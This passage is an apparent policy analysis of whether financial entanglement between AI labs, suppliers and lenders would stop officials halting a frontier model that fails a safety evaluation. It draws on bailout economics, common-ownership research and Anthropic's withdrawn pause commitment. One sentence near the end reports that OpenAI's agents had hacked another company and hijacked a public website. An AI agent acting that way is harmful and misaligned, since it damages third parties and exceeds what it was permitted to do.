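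In a letter to two White House officials, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the government "has no choice but to step in with public funds".

However, Leicht doubts that a bailout was ever likely. Governments have rescued large firms for their jobs or their strategic value, and OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, which is not a swing state. A collapse of the AI boom would weaken the claim that AI was strategically vital. Other companies could reuse much of the computing capacity, and AI is so unpopular that a rescue could hurt the politicians who approved it. Most of these points also weaken the case that a halt is impossible, because politicians with nothing to gain from rescuing an unpopular company may benefit from restraining it.

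### The "backstop" episode

OpenAI came close to publicly asking for a rescue guarantee on 5 November 2025. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal event that the company was looking to banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments to help finance chips. According to the transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025), she spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". With such a guarantee, lenders would charge less interest and lend a larger share of the chips' price. Friar replied "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

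She withdrew the remark the same day, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". On 6 November David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the United States had at least five major frontier model companies and that if one failed, others would take its place (*Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres (*Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, Bloomberg, 2025).

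In a later letter to Altman, Warren (2026) pointed out that his denial had not ruled out federal loans and guarantees for the industry as a whole. On 27 October, nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. It had also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, including makers of the electrical equipment that data centres need.

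In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), recorded on 17 October, Altman was asked whether the government would have to insure AI companies as it insures nuclear plants. He called the government the "insurer of last resort" for anything sufficiently huge, and said he expected it to end up in that role for AI because the economic impact would be so large. He also said he didn't want it to write the companies' insurance policies.

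The episode shows that OpenAI's leaders had thought about public support and understood how it would make borrowing cheaper, but not that lenders were counting on a rescue. Lenders who expected one should have worried less about default at the companies that depend on OpenAI. Yet the price of insuring the debt of Oracle, one of OpenAI's main suppliers of computing capacity, had risen by nearly 50 percent in a month, according to Dow Jones' *Is AI Too Big to Fail?* (2025). No one was discussing a safety halt, either. Friar wanted help to build more, and the officials who refused were thinking about bad investments.

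Sacks's reason for refusing was that other labs can replace one that goes bankrupt. By the same reasoning, they can also replace one model that fails a test, but this doesn't extend to the whole industry. Later that month Sacks warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and wrote, "We can't afford to go backwards." The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* took this as support for Friar's request, although Sacks then repeated that he opposed bailouts for individual companies. An official with these views could accept a halt of one lab's model and still resist a rule that stopped every lab at once.

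OpenAI has since proposed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Altman says he wants to share AI's gains with the public. If the government accepted, it might later have to halt OpenAI's models, which could reduce the value of its own shares.

### Why a costly threat is not believed

Governments sometimes abandon promises that were sensible when they made them. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will find it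 better to protect them than to let them flood, so they build anyway and the government pays for the defences.

A promise to halt dangerous models could fail in the same way. Suppose, using an invented figure, that leaving a failed model on sale would cause 10 units of expected harm.

1. The government announces that it will halt any model that fails its evaluation.
2. Firms decide how much to borrow against future sales. If they borrow little, a halt costs the economy 4 units. If they borrow heavily, losses spread and it costs 14.
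3. A model fails. If firms have borrowed little, the official halts it, because 4 is less than 10. If they have borrowed heavily, the official leaves it on sale, because 14 is more than 10.
4. Firms foresee this, so they borrow heavily and the threat has no effect.

The public suffers 10 units of harm. If the government had been unable to break its promise, firms would have borrowed less and the halt would have cost only 4 units.

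Kydland and Prescott express the mistake as a missing term in an equation. Let S be public welfare, x₁ the amount firms borrow before the test, x₂ what they do after it, and π₂ the length of the halt. X₁ and X₂ describe how firms' choices respond to policy. An official who decides only after the test chooses π₂ so that:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

The best plan includes one more term on the left:

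(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

This term measures the effect of a halt's expected length on how much firms borrow in advance, and the resulting effect on public welfare. By the time a model fails, firms have already borrowed, so the official ignores this effect. Even a well-informed, well-meaning official can make this mistake.

The argument assumes that officials are free to change their minds, that firms can predict they will, and that the halt would look worse than the danger. It also assumes that firms borrow more because they expect leniency. That is hard to show for AI companies, which would borrow heavily anyway if they expected strong demand. Anthropic also says it chooses commitments it could meet even if growth were low, which suggests it isn't relying on leniency.

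Kydland and Prescott propose a simple rule that officials can't change quickly. For AI, this could be a law that makes a halt automatic after a failed evaluation. The informal US arrangement is close to the opposite.

### Why firms choose to be exposed together

A whole industry that behaves recklessly might force a government to help it, though a single firm usually can't. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, modeled this problem mathematically for banks. Each bank can keep spare cash for a crisis, or it can rely on short-term loans, which let it grow faster but leave it short of money in one. The central bank can then help by cutting interest rates.

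Cutting rates also has side effects, such as encouraging bad investments elsewhere in the economy. These side effects are about the same whether the cut saves two banks or two hundred, but the benefit grows with the number of banks in trouble, so the central bank cuts rates only if many need help. A careful bank earns less than its rivals in good years, and its caution helps it little in a crisis because the rescue protects everyone. Farhi and Tirole conclude that "it is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles". Banks even prefer to take the same risks as one another, so that they get into trouble at the same time.

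The central bank also has to be tempted to rescue banks once the crisis arrives. In the model, each unit of a troubled bank's business needs one unit of new money to continue. Lenders will provide only ρ₀ of it, the amount the bank can credibly promise to repay, so the public has to cover the remaining 1 − ρ₀. The central bank is tempted to step in only if β, the value it places on keeping that unit going, is greater than 1 − ρ₀. Otherwise it lets the business shrink, and banks can't count on a rescue.

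For AI, the equivalent of a rescue would be a decision to spare a failed model. The argument would run as follows:

1. Labs, cloud companies and lenders choose whether to keep enough cash to survive a halt.
2. A model fails its evaluation, and an official has to decide whether to halt it.
3. Sparing it has costs that don't depend on how many firms it helps, such as the danger to the public and the damage to the official's credibility.
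4. The losses avoided do depend on how many firms are exposed, so the official spares the model only if many are.
5. Each firm expects the others to take the risk, and therefore takes it too.

This version of the argument depends on a halt hurting many firms at once. In the basic banking model, a crisis hits every bank together, but a failed evaluation normally concerns one lab, and its competitors may gain customers. The argument applies better if the same danger appears in every lab's models, or if investors take one halt as a sign that others will follow. It also depends on officials regarding the danger as smaller than the financial loss, so it applies better to minor faults than to grave ones.

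Even under these assumptions, leniency isn't inevitable. Farhi and Tirole's model always has another stable outcome, in which banks expect the authorities to be tough and so keep enough cash, leaving the authorities no reason to rescue them. Similarly, if labs and lenders expected halts to go ahead, they would prepare for them, and each halt would cause smaller financial losses.

### Halting the model and supporting the creditors

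The comparison with banks is weakest where it treats sparing a model as a rescue. The rescues that Farhi and Tirole study provide money or cheaper credit. A loan can keep a bank operating without itself putting a dangerous product on the market, whereas sparing a model protects a firm's income only by leaving the danger in place.

An official can therefore deal with the danger and the losses separately, by halting the model and lending to the firms that the halt would otherwise bankrupt. In the invented example, a halt cost 14 units when firms had borrowed heavily, and 10 of those units came from losses spreading between firms. If emergency loans could prevent that spread at a cost of 3 units, the halt and the loans would together cost 7. That is less than the 10 units of harm from leaving the model on sale, so the official would have a reason to keep the promise to halt.

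Firms would still have a reason to borrow too much, because they would expect the loans. Taxpayers would bear that cost, but the dangerous model would be off the market. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect bailouts than to expect that officials would leave dangerous models on sale.

Emergency loans work best for a firm that is temporarily short of cash. If a halt lasted for years and the lab had no other product that sold as well, a loan would only delay its failure. Loans to creditors also do little for shareholders. The political pressure that Hall describes comes mainly from falling share prices, which could keep falling if investors expected the government to hold back future models too.

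Officials may also find it harder to approve financial support than to decide against a halt, because voters may never notice that decision. Leicht expects them to punish a bailout. To protect taxpayers, the White House promised not to bail out AI companies. But an official who keeps that promise can't use loans to reduce the financial losses from a halt, and may find it easier to leave the model on sale.

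## The case that a halt is still possible and that other pressures matter more

People who think a halt is still possible expect most of the model's customers to switch to another model and the largest funders to absorb the losses. If customers could switch, an official who has ruled out loans would find a halt easier to order. Proponents of this view blame resistance to halts mainly on competition between labs, rivalry with China and dislike of regulation. Many of the writers cited for it were discussing bankruptcies or the pace of AI research, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to a model that fails an evaluation.

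### Customers can move to other models

David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025, saying that other frontier labs would replace one that failed, according to Semafor's *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*. Gary Marcus also argued, in *A tale of two AI capitalisms*, that Google could readily take OpenAI's place. The industry should absorb a halt more easily than a bankruptcy, because the lab stays open and can offer customers its previous model.

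Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab withdraws a model that earns $100 million a week. Customers who paid $50 million of that go back to the lab's previous model, those who paid $40 million switch to rival labs, and those who paid $10 million stop using AI for the work. The lab loses $50 million a week, but the industry loses only $10 million, so a chipmaker that supplies every lab would lose little business. If the lab had held the model back before release, no customer would have had to switch.

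Some evidence suggests that customers do switch. In June 2026 Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, described the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models as "existential" and said that some open-source models were just as good, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz thought this was probably because customers disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Revenue still rose 45 percent in three months, to $16.8 billion, so the slowdown reflected a shift in new spending more than a loss of existing customers.

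If a lab's model is halted, its customers can easily switch to a rival, which hurts the lab but protects the industry. Kahn found that Anthropic's customers can leave far more easily than Anthropic can escape its computing bills. But customers who switch move their spending to a rival, and this weakens the too-big-to-fail argument, which depends on losses spreading beyond one company.

### When switching fails

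Some customers can't switch models quickly. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note, puts Claude Code, the company's programming tool, at 54 percent of the business market for AI coding. Companies have built it into the automated systems that test and release their software, and the note judges that swapping in another model would not dislodge it. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, but switching costs last longer. This mainly hinders a move to a rival, since an older Claude model would probably work with most of the same systems, though it would not be a useful replacement if it had the same fault as the halted model.

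Rivals would also need enough chips to serve the new customers. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* describes computing capacity as a possible bottleneck at current growth rates, because contracted data centres may not yet have power or permits. A halt would free some of the lab's reserved capacity, but the lab might prefer to use it for research. Anthropic's largest deals cover three kinds of chip, according to InterCapital, so a rival might have to adapt its software before using that capacity.

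Switching to another lab's model fails more seriously if every lab's model has the same fault, which could happen because labs build their models in similar ways. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means making AI systems act as their developers intend. Pachocki was writing about the pace of development, but weak monitoring could also cause several labs' models to fail a release test.

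In an industry-wide halt, the customers who paid $40 million in the invented example would have no rival to move to. They could go back to older models, and the industry would lose the extra revenue that the newest ones earn. If the older American models shared the fault, the main substitutes left would be Chinese models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) noted that these don't have to beat OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to spread, as long as they are useful and available. An official would therefore find an industry-wide halt much harder to defend than a halt of one model.

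### What the largest funders can afford

Even if most customers switched, the halted lab's suppliers and shareholders could lose money. The blogger Noah Smith argued in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (2025) that the deals between AI companies were less alarming than they looked. He contrasted round-tripping with vendor finance. In round-tripping, two start-ups secretly buy advertising from each other, so both report more revenue although neither has earned anything. In vendor finance, a company such as General Motors lends customers the money to buy its cars, which they actually want.

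Smith thought Nvidia's deal with OpenAI was closer to vendor finance. Payments for chips go only from OpenAI to Nvidia, and OpenAI needs the chips for its main business. Nvidia was worth about nine times as much as OpenAI and could raise money more cheaply, so it made sense for Nvidia to help pay for them. Nvidia's share price hardly moved when the companies announced the deal, which suggests investors did not mistake it for a windfall.

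Smith accepted that Nvidia would lose twice if OpenAI failed, as a supplier and as a shareholder. However, almost all of Nvidia's revenue came from data centres, so a general AI crash would devastate it with or without the shares. Investing in several labs could also make Nvidia less dependent on its largest customers, four of which had provided more than half of its revenue in one recent quarter. Smith concluded, in the essay republished by Asia Times (2025), that the deals make the system more vulnerable to an AI crash but less vulnerable to the failure of any one AI company except Nvidia, on which all the others depend.

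Halting one lab's model would be less severe than the failure of one company, so Smith's analysis suggests that the industry could absorb it. An order stopping every lab would be closer to the crash that he thought the deals would make worse.

Investors and analysts made a similar case to DW in August 2026. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, said the main funders' strong balance sheets, cash flows and credit reduced the near-term risks. He worried more about interest rates, because AI companies expect most of their profits far in the future and higher rates make those profits worth less today. ING's Jan Frederik Slijkerman saw no systemic risk in the ties and thought real demand supported the boom, even if some companies disappointed.

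Later disclosures weaken this case. Tan and Slijkerman spoke before Nvidia disclosed its guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data centres, and before the Federal Reserve published its $3 trillion count of commitments. A funder that has already promised its future cash has less to spare in a crisis. The Ohio guarantee is also for a single customer's campus, which does not fit well with Smith's idea that Nvidia is spreading its risks. But if the guarantee covers the value of the buildings and not OpenAI's rent, another lab could move in, and Nvidia would depend more on overall demand for AI than on OpenAI.

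The debt figures are less worrying if only one model is halted. Chicago Booth estimated that hyperscaler bonds, at the safest end of the market, came to about $520 billion. Specialist computing companies had borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets, and this debt is much riskier. Private credit came to roughly $200 billion, but that figure was partly guesswork, and support from vendors was growing and hard to see. Most of the known debt therefore belongs to companies that could survive the loss of one lab's business for some time. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) warned that a shortfall in AI revenue could hit chipmakers, labs, cloud companies and lenders at once, but that would take a much wider loss of demand than one halt would cause.

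Some of the commitments are also less binding than they look. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to InterCapital, but could limit further payments to about $3.75 billion by giving 90 days' notice. Anthropic was also earning money by the third quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, according to Mowshowitz.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

A lab that can afford a halt may still be unwilling to carry one out. From September 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

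The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains the change as a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

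A halt does little economic harm if customers can move to a rival's model. But if that model is just as dangerous, the halted lab gives up income without making the public much safer. Even a lab with no debts therefore has a reason to refuse to act alone.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy still described circumstances in which the company would delay both development and deployment. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similarly capable model, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. If all its competitors could make such an argument, it would delay until its own safeguards were at least as good. Anthropic would judge for itself whether these conditions applied, and admitted that it would often lack the information to know. Anthropic says it had revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

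In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous. By the time longer laboratory studies had finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and said one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards. It did not mention its investors or computing bills.

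A company would be unlikely to admit that it had weakened a safety promise for its investors. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* noted that Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month, at a valuation of $380 billion. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers no longer expected Anthropic to take safety measures that would interfere much with its business plans. The timing is suggestive but weak evidence. Anthropic also announced large deals in November 2025 and April 2026, so a change in almost any month would have fallen close to a deal.

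### China and opposition to regulation

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on labs to slow AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed similar views. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), a collection of experts' comments, assessed the labs' new commitments, the state of the technology and the danger to humanity. Much of the public argument that followed was about China.

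House Speaker Mike Johnson said the US could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted labs to be accountable for what they made but also stressed staying ahead. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, relayed both remarks from Reuters in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering".

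*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, by Carnegie Endowment researchers Leicht and Singer (2026), sets out what a coordinated slowdown would require. Labs would have to agree on what a slower pace means, let someone check that they kept to it, and get the government to remove legal barriers and stop anyone from defecting. Leicht warned that if even one major developer refused, almost as much risk would remain. He noted that President Trump had shown no interest and that some people thought antitrust law could block cooperation between labs. Singer thought China's position might change once its own companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their models.

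Governments face much the same difficulty as labs. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argued that a workable pact would need shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, because restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too.

Rivalry with China is a better argument against a training pause than against a deployment halt. If a US lab keeps a finished model from the public, it can still use the model in its own research and, in some cases, offer it to the government. The country loses sales, and perhaps foreign customers to Chinese models, but keeps the technology.

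Johnson also said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Someone who holds that view on principle would oppose an order to halt a model even if no supplier had lent the lab money, but should not object if the lab halted it voluntarily. The administration dislikes regulation, but it still imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

### How to tell these pressures apart from financial ties

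The reasons officials and executives give publicly are a poor guide to their motives, because competition with China is easier to defend than concern about share prices. Lawfare described how a trade group and a tech lobbyist used the race with China to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The rivalry could also be used to argue for public money. Semafor quoted the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thought bailouts would be the natural endpoint if politicians believed that winning the race was existential.

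A better method is to ask what would make the resistance go away.

| Source of resistance | What should make a halt easier | Who should resist even without the other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | Large cash reserves, or creditors who agree to wait | Labs with heavy commitments, and their suppliers |
| Competition between labs | A halt that applies to every lab | Any lab with close rivals, however rich |
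| Rivalry with China | Limits on Chinese labs that the US can verify | Officials who fear losing a strategic lead |
| Opposition to regulation | A voluntary halt | Politicians who oppose government orders in any industry |

Google is a useful comparison because its AI lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to a very profitable company and doesn't need loans from its suppliers. If financial ties were the main obstacle, its leaders should find it easier than other labs' leaders to slow down alone. According to Semafor, however, the chief executives of both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators. This suggests that competition is the main obstacle, although the comparison is imperfect because Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing capacity.

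Labs' views on a joint slowdown are also evidence of whether they fear rivals or creditors more. A lab that mainly fears its rivals should welcome a slowdown, while one that mainly fears its creditors should dislike it, because its bills would stay the same while its revenue grew more slowly. In June 2026 Anthropic, despite its huge computing commitments, said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" (Channels Television's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development*). OpenAI has gone further and slowed work on its own Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). These examples suggest that labs fear rivals more, but a lab risks little by supporting a slowdown that governments seem unlikely to arrange, and both cases concern development more than withdrawing a product from paying customers.

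American fears of losing an AI race to China, which give politicians a reason to oppose a halt, date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The circular deals came years later, so they can't have created this argument, although they may have given more people a reason to repeat it. The economy has since become a larger part of the case against slowing down. By July 2026 roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to AI, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) listed both economic and geopolitical stakes as obstacles.

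### Do the ties make competition fiercer?

Someone who blames financial ties could reply that those ties add to the competitive pressure. A lab that has promised to buy years of computing capacity has to grow to pay for it, so it can't afford to lose customers to a rival.

The figures partly support this reply. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $67 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year from 30 September 2026. Its revenue would have to rise by roughly three-quarters to cover the later payments, which average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. At the 45 percent quarterly growth that disappointed some observers, it would reach that level in less than six months, and its cash could cover the shortfall if growth took longer.

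Competition also helps explain why labs sign such large contracts. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it managed to use AI to build better AI. That work needs a great deal of computing capacity. If labs signed the contracts to keep up with one another, cancelling them would not end the race. Google faces the same pressure even though it does not need its suppliers' money.

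Even so, the contracts can make losing customers more dangerous. A lab without them could accept a smaller market share and cut its spending, but a lab with fixed bills and little cash might go bankrupt. The ties should therefore matter most for labs that still depend on new funding, and least for labs that have cash or can leave their contracts at short notice.

Financial ties would matter more if a halt applied to every lab. No lab would have to fear losing customers to a domestic rival, so the competitive objection would largely disappear. But the labs would still owe their suppliers, and all their incomes would stop growing at once.

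## The case that investors may gain from a halt

Some funders own part of several labs, or sell to all of them, so they can recover at one lab some of what they lose at another. A slower race would also let the labs spend less on research. On this view, financial ties can sometimes favour restraint, though funders would have obvious reasons to object if every lab's income stopped growing at once.

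### Owning part of two rivals

Common ownership means the same investor holds shares in competing firms. Microsoft and Nvidia, for example, have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose halting a model costs lab A 10 units of profit, and lab B gains 6 because some of A's customers switch to it. Whether an investor gains or loses depends on how much of each lab it owns.

| Investor's holdings | Loss on A | Gain on B | Total |
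|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of A | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 10% of A and 10% of B | −1.0 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| 5% of A and 10% of B | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| 10% of A and all of B | −1.0 | +6.0 | +5.0 |

An investor with equal stakes in A and B loses less from the halt, but still loses money unless B gains more than A loses. The investor profits only if its stake in B is more than two-thirds larger than its stake in A.

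The investor in the last row resembles Google, which owns an AI lab and part of Anthropic. Such an investor would profit from a halt at A whether or not A's model was dangerous. If B had to halt instead, and A gained 6, the same investor would lose 9.4.

An investor's gains and losses affect the decision only if the lab's managers take them into account. Economists model this with a weight, λ (lambda), that A's managers put on B's profit. Suppose a halt would also save A an amount L in lawsuits and lost reputation. Managers who care only about A halt the model if L is greater than 10. Managers who also put weight λ on B's profit halt it if L + 6λ is greater than 10. If the same people own both labs in equal proportions, λ is 1, and the managers halt the model if L is greater than 4.

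The weight depends on which owners have influence over A:

λ = Σ γᵢbᵢ / Σ γᵢaᵢ

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are investor i's shares in the profits of A and B, and γᵢ is that investor's influence over A. An investor with no influence over A adds nothing to either sum, no matter how much of B it owns.

### Selling to both labs

The income of a chipmaker that supplies both labs A and B depends on their total orders. If A's chip orders fall by 4 units and B's rise by 4 to serve its new customers, the chipmaker's income is unchanged. That income falls if some customers stop using AI or if B already has spare chips.

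A cloud company may even earn more for a while if A has a take-or-pay commitment, because A keeps paying for capacity it no longer needs while B pays for more. If A stopped paying, the cloud company might find another use for that capacity. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), one cloud company noted internally that it could resell the infrastructure built for its partner lab or use it itself. Finding another use would be harder if every lab had to stop, because no rival would be growing.

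### Evidence from airlines

The best-known evidence that common ownership changes firms' behaviour comes from US airlines. In *Anti-Competitive Effects Of Common Ownership*, a 2017 working paper whose final version came out in 2018, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu treated each route as a separate market. For every pair of airlines on a route, they multiplied the two market shares by the weight that one airline would give the other's profit, and added up the results to get an index for the route. They compared changes in this index with changes in fares on the same route between 2001 and 2014. Comparing each route with itself over time rules out many other explanations for high fares, such as a route's length.

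"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" estimated that airline fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. By comparison, the industry's average net profit margin in 2015 was 4 percent. Passenger numbers tended to fall as common ownership rose, so growing demand probably didn't cause the higher fares.

A second test used BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors in 2009, which combined the shareholdings of two large fund managers. Airline shares were a small part of those holdings, so expectations about fares probably did not motivate the deal. Fares rose more on routes where the deal increased common ownership. This test suggested that common ownership as a whole raised fares by 10 to 12 percent, although the purchase itself added only about half a percent.

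Airfares could rise without fund managers telling airlines to raise them. Azar and colleagues suggested that if an airline's largest owners never press it to compete harder, its executives can enjoy a "quiet life" with high margins.

Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argued that the correlation between common ownership and airfares was probably spurious. Because the common ownership index combines market shares with ownership, they replaced each part in turn with placebo data. The link with fares remained when they replaced the ownership data but disappeared when they replaced the market shares. The link also weakened when they changed the assumptions about who controls a bankrupt airline. At least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied.

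Isabel Tecu, one of the original researchers, had answered an earlier version of this criticism in *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years* (Tecu, 2021). She wrote that the effect became stronger when the team left out the bankruptcies altogether, and argued that failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. But she acknowledged that market shares may change for the same reasons as fares, a more serious problem that the original study had only partly dealt with.

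In *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar and Vives found that fares rose with common ownership among airlines but fell when airlines' owners also held more shares in other industries. Holdings by the three largest fund managers, including BlackRock, were associated with lower fares, which is hard to reconcile with the BlackRock test. The effect on airlines therefore remains disputed. Even if it is real, raising prices by a few percent is a much smaller step than withdrawing a product.

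### From airlines to AI labs

According to Tecu, the theory assumes that weaker competition raises competitors' profits, that owners want to maximize the value of everything they hold, and that firms take their owners' interests into account.

The first assumption is plausible for a shared slowdown in research. Anthropic spends far more on computing for research than on serving customers, so labs that slowed down together might save a lot, though take-or-pay contracts would delay the savings. Tecu points out that even investors with shares in only one firm benefit when a whole industry competes less, although common owners benefit more. A deployment halt is different because it removes a product that customers pay for.

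The second assumption can work against restraint when an investor is also a supplier. An airline shareholder who also owns hotels may prefer cheap flights because they bring in guests. Similarly, Nvidia benefits when labs race because racing uses more chips. Its quarterly revenue is almost as large as the total value of its stakes in customers, so it probably has more to lose from lower chip sales than to gain from weaker competition between labs.

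The third assumption is doubtful for Anthropic, whose business partners mainly hold non-voting stock. If influence comes only from votes, those shares have no effect on λ. The "quiet life" explanation also fits AI labs poorly. Their founders compete hard without encouragement from shareholders, so passive investors would probably leave the race as it is.

### The rights of cloud investors

Shareholders without votes may still have influence through contracts. FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The companies supplied information until September 2024, so the findings predate Microsoft's and Nvidia's investments in Anthropic.

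The partnerships gave the cloud companies equity and a share of the labs' revenue. At least one let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one required the lab to give advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. An investor could use such rights to argue for or against a halt before it began, but not to make the decision.

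Other terms could affect how a halt works. At least one lab could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. Withholding the model from everyone would not break this rule, but testing it first with a few of the lab's own customers might.

Several partnerships also gave the cloud company access to the lab's core technology, sometimes with the right to test it or sell products based on it. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". A partner might therefore be able to keep using technology that the lab had withdrawn, depending on the contract.

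Plaintiffs in at least one US antitrust case allege that an investor held back a lab's sales. They accuse Microsoft and OpenAI of restricting OpenAI's output and setting a minimum price for ChatGPT products, according to MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI move to dismiss US antitrust claims*. Both companies have asked the court to dismiss the claims. Even if the plaintiffs are right, the companies held back sales for profit, not in response to a dangerous model.

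### Commercial motives for slowing down

Sceptics saw similar motives behind the labs' September 2026 calls for a slowdown. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, a commentary first published by The Conversation, argued that a pause could delay strict legislation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, and would give the labs time to earn back what they had spent on existing models. It also argued that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep out smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones.

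In *Silicon Valley Discovered That AI Is Dangerous*, a Hebrew commentary for the Israeli news site Ynet, Kahan (2026) added that the calls came just as the companies' money was running out. He also pointed to investor pressure and competition from open-source models.

New rules would probably be easier for the largest labs to follow. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams to comply. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the companies' sincerity because they wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption.

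A shortage of cash explains some labs' behaviour better than others'. OpenAI was still well short of its original funding target in early November, but Anthropic had ample cash, and Google, whose AI chief Demis Hassabis also supported the proposals, has other very profitable businesses. President Trump said that strong rules would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

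A commercial benefit also doesn't show that the safety reason is false. A company that makes fire doors profits from fire regulations, but fires are still dangerous. Both commentaries accept that the risks of AI are real. Before the September calls, OpenAI's agents had already hacked another company and hijacked a public website.

Slower research can save money, so a lab may still have commercial reasons to prefer it to withdrawing a model. The September calls are therefore weak evidence that labs or their investors would accept a deployment halt.

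### Antitrust limits on an agreed halt

Investors with shares in several labs might gain most if all the labs slowed down together, but an agreement to do so could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms (the "rule of reason"), but they treat some agreements as illegal per se, regardless of their justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that a court might put a coordinated pause in the same category.

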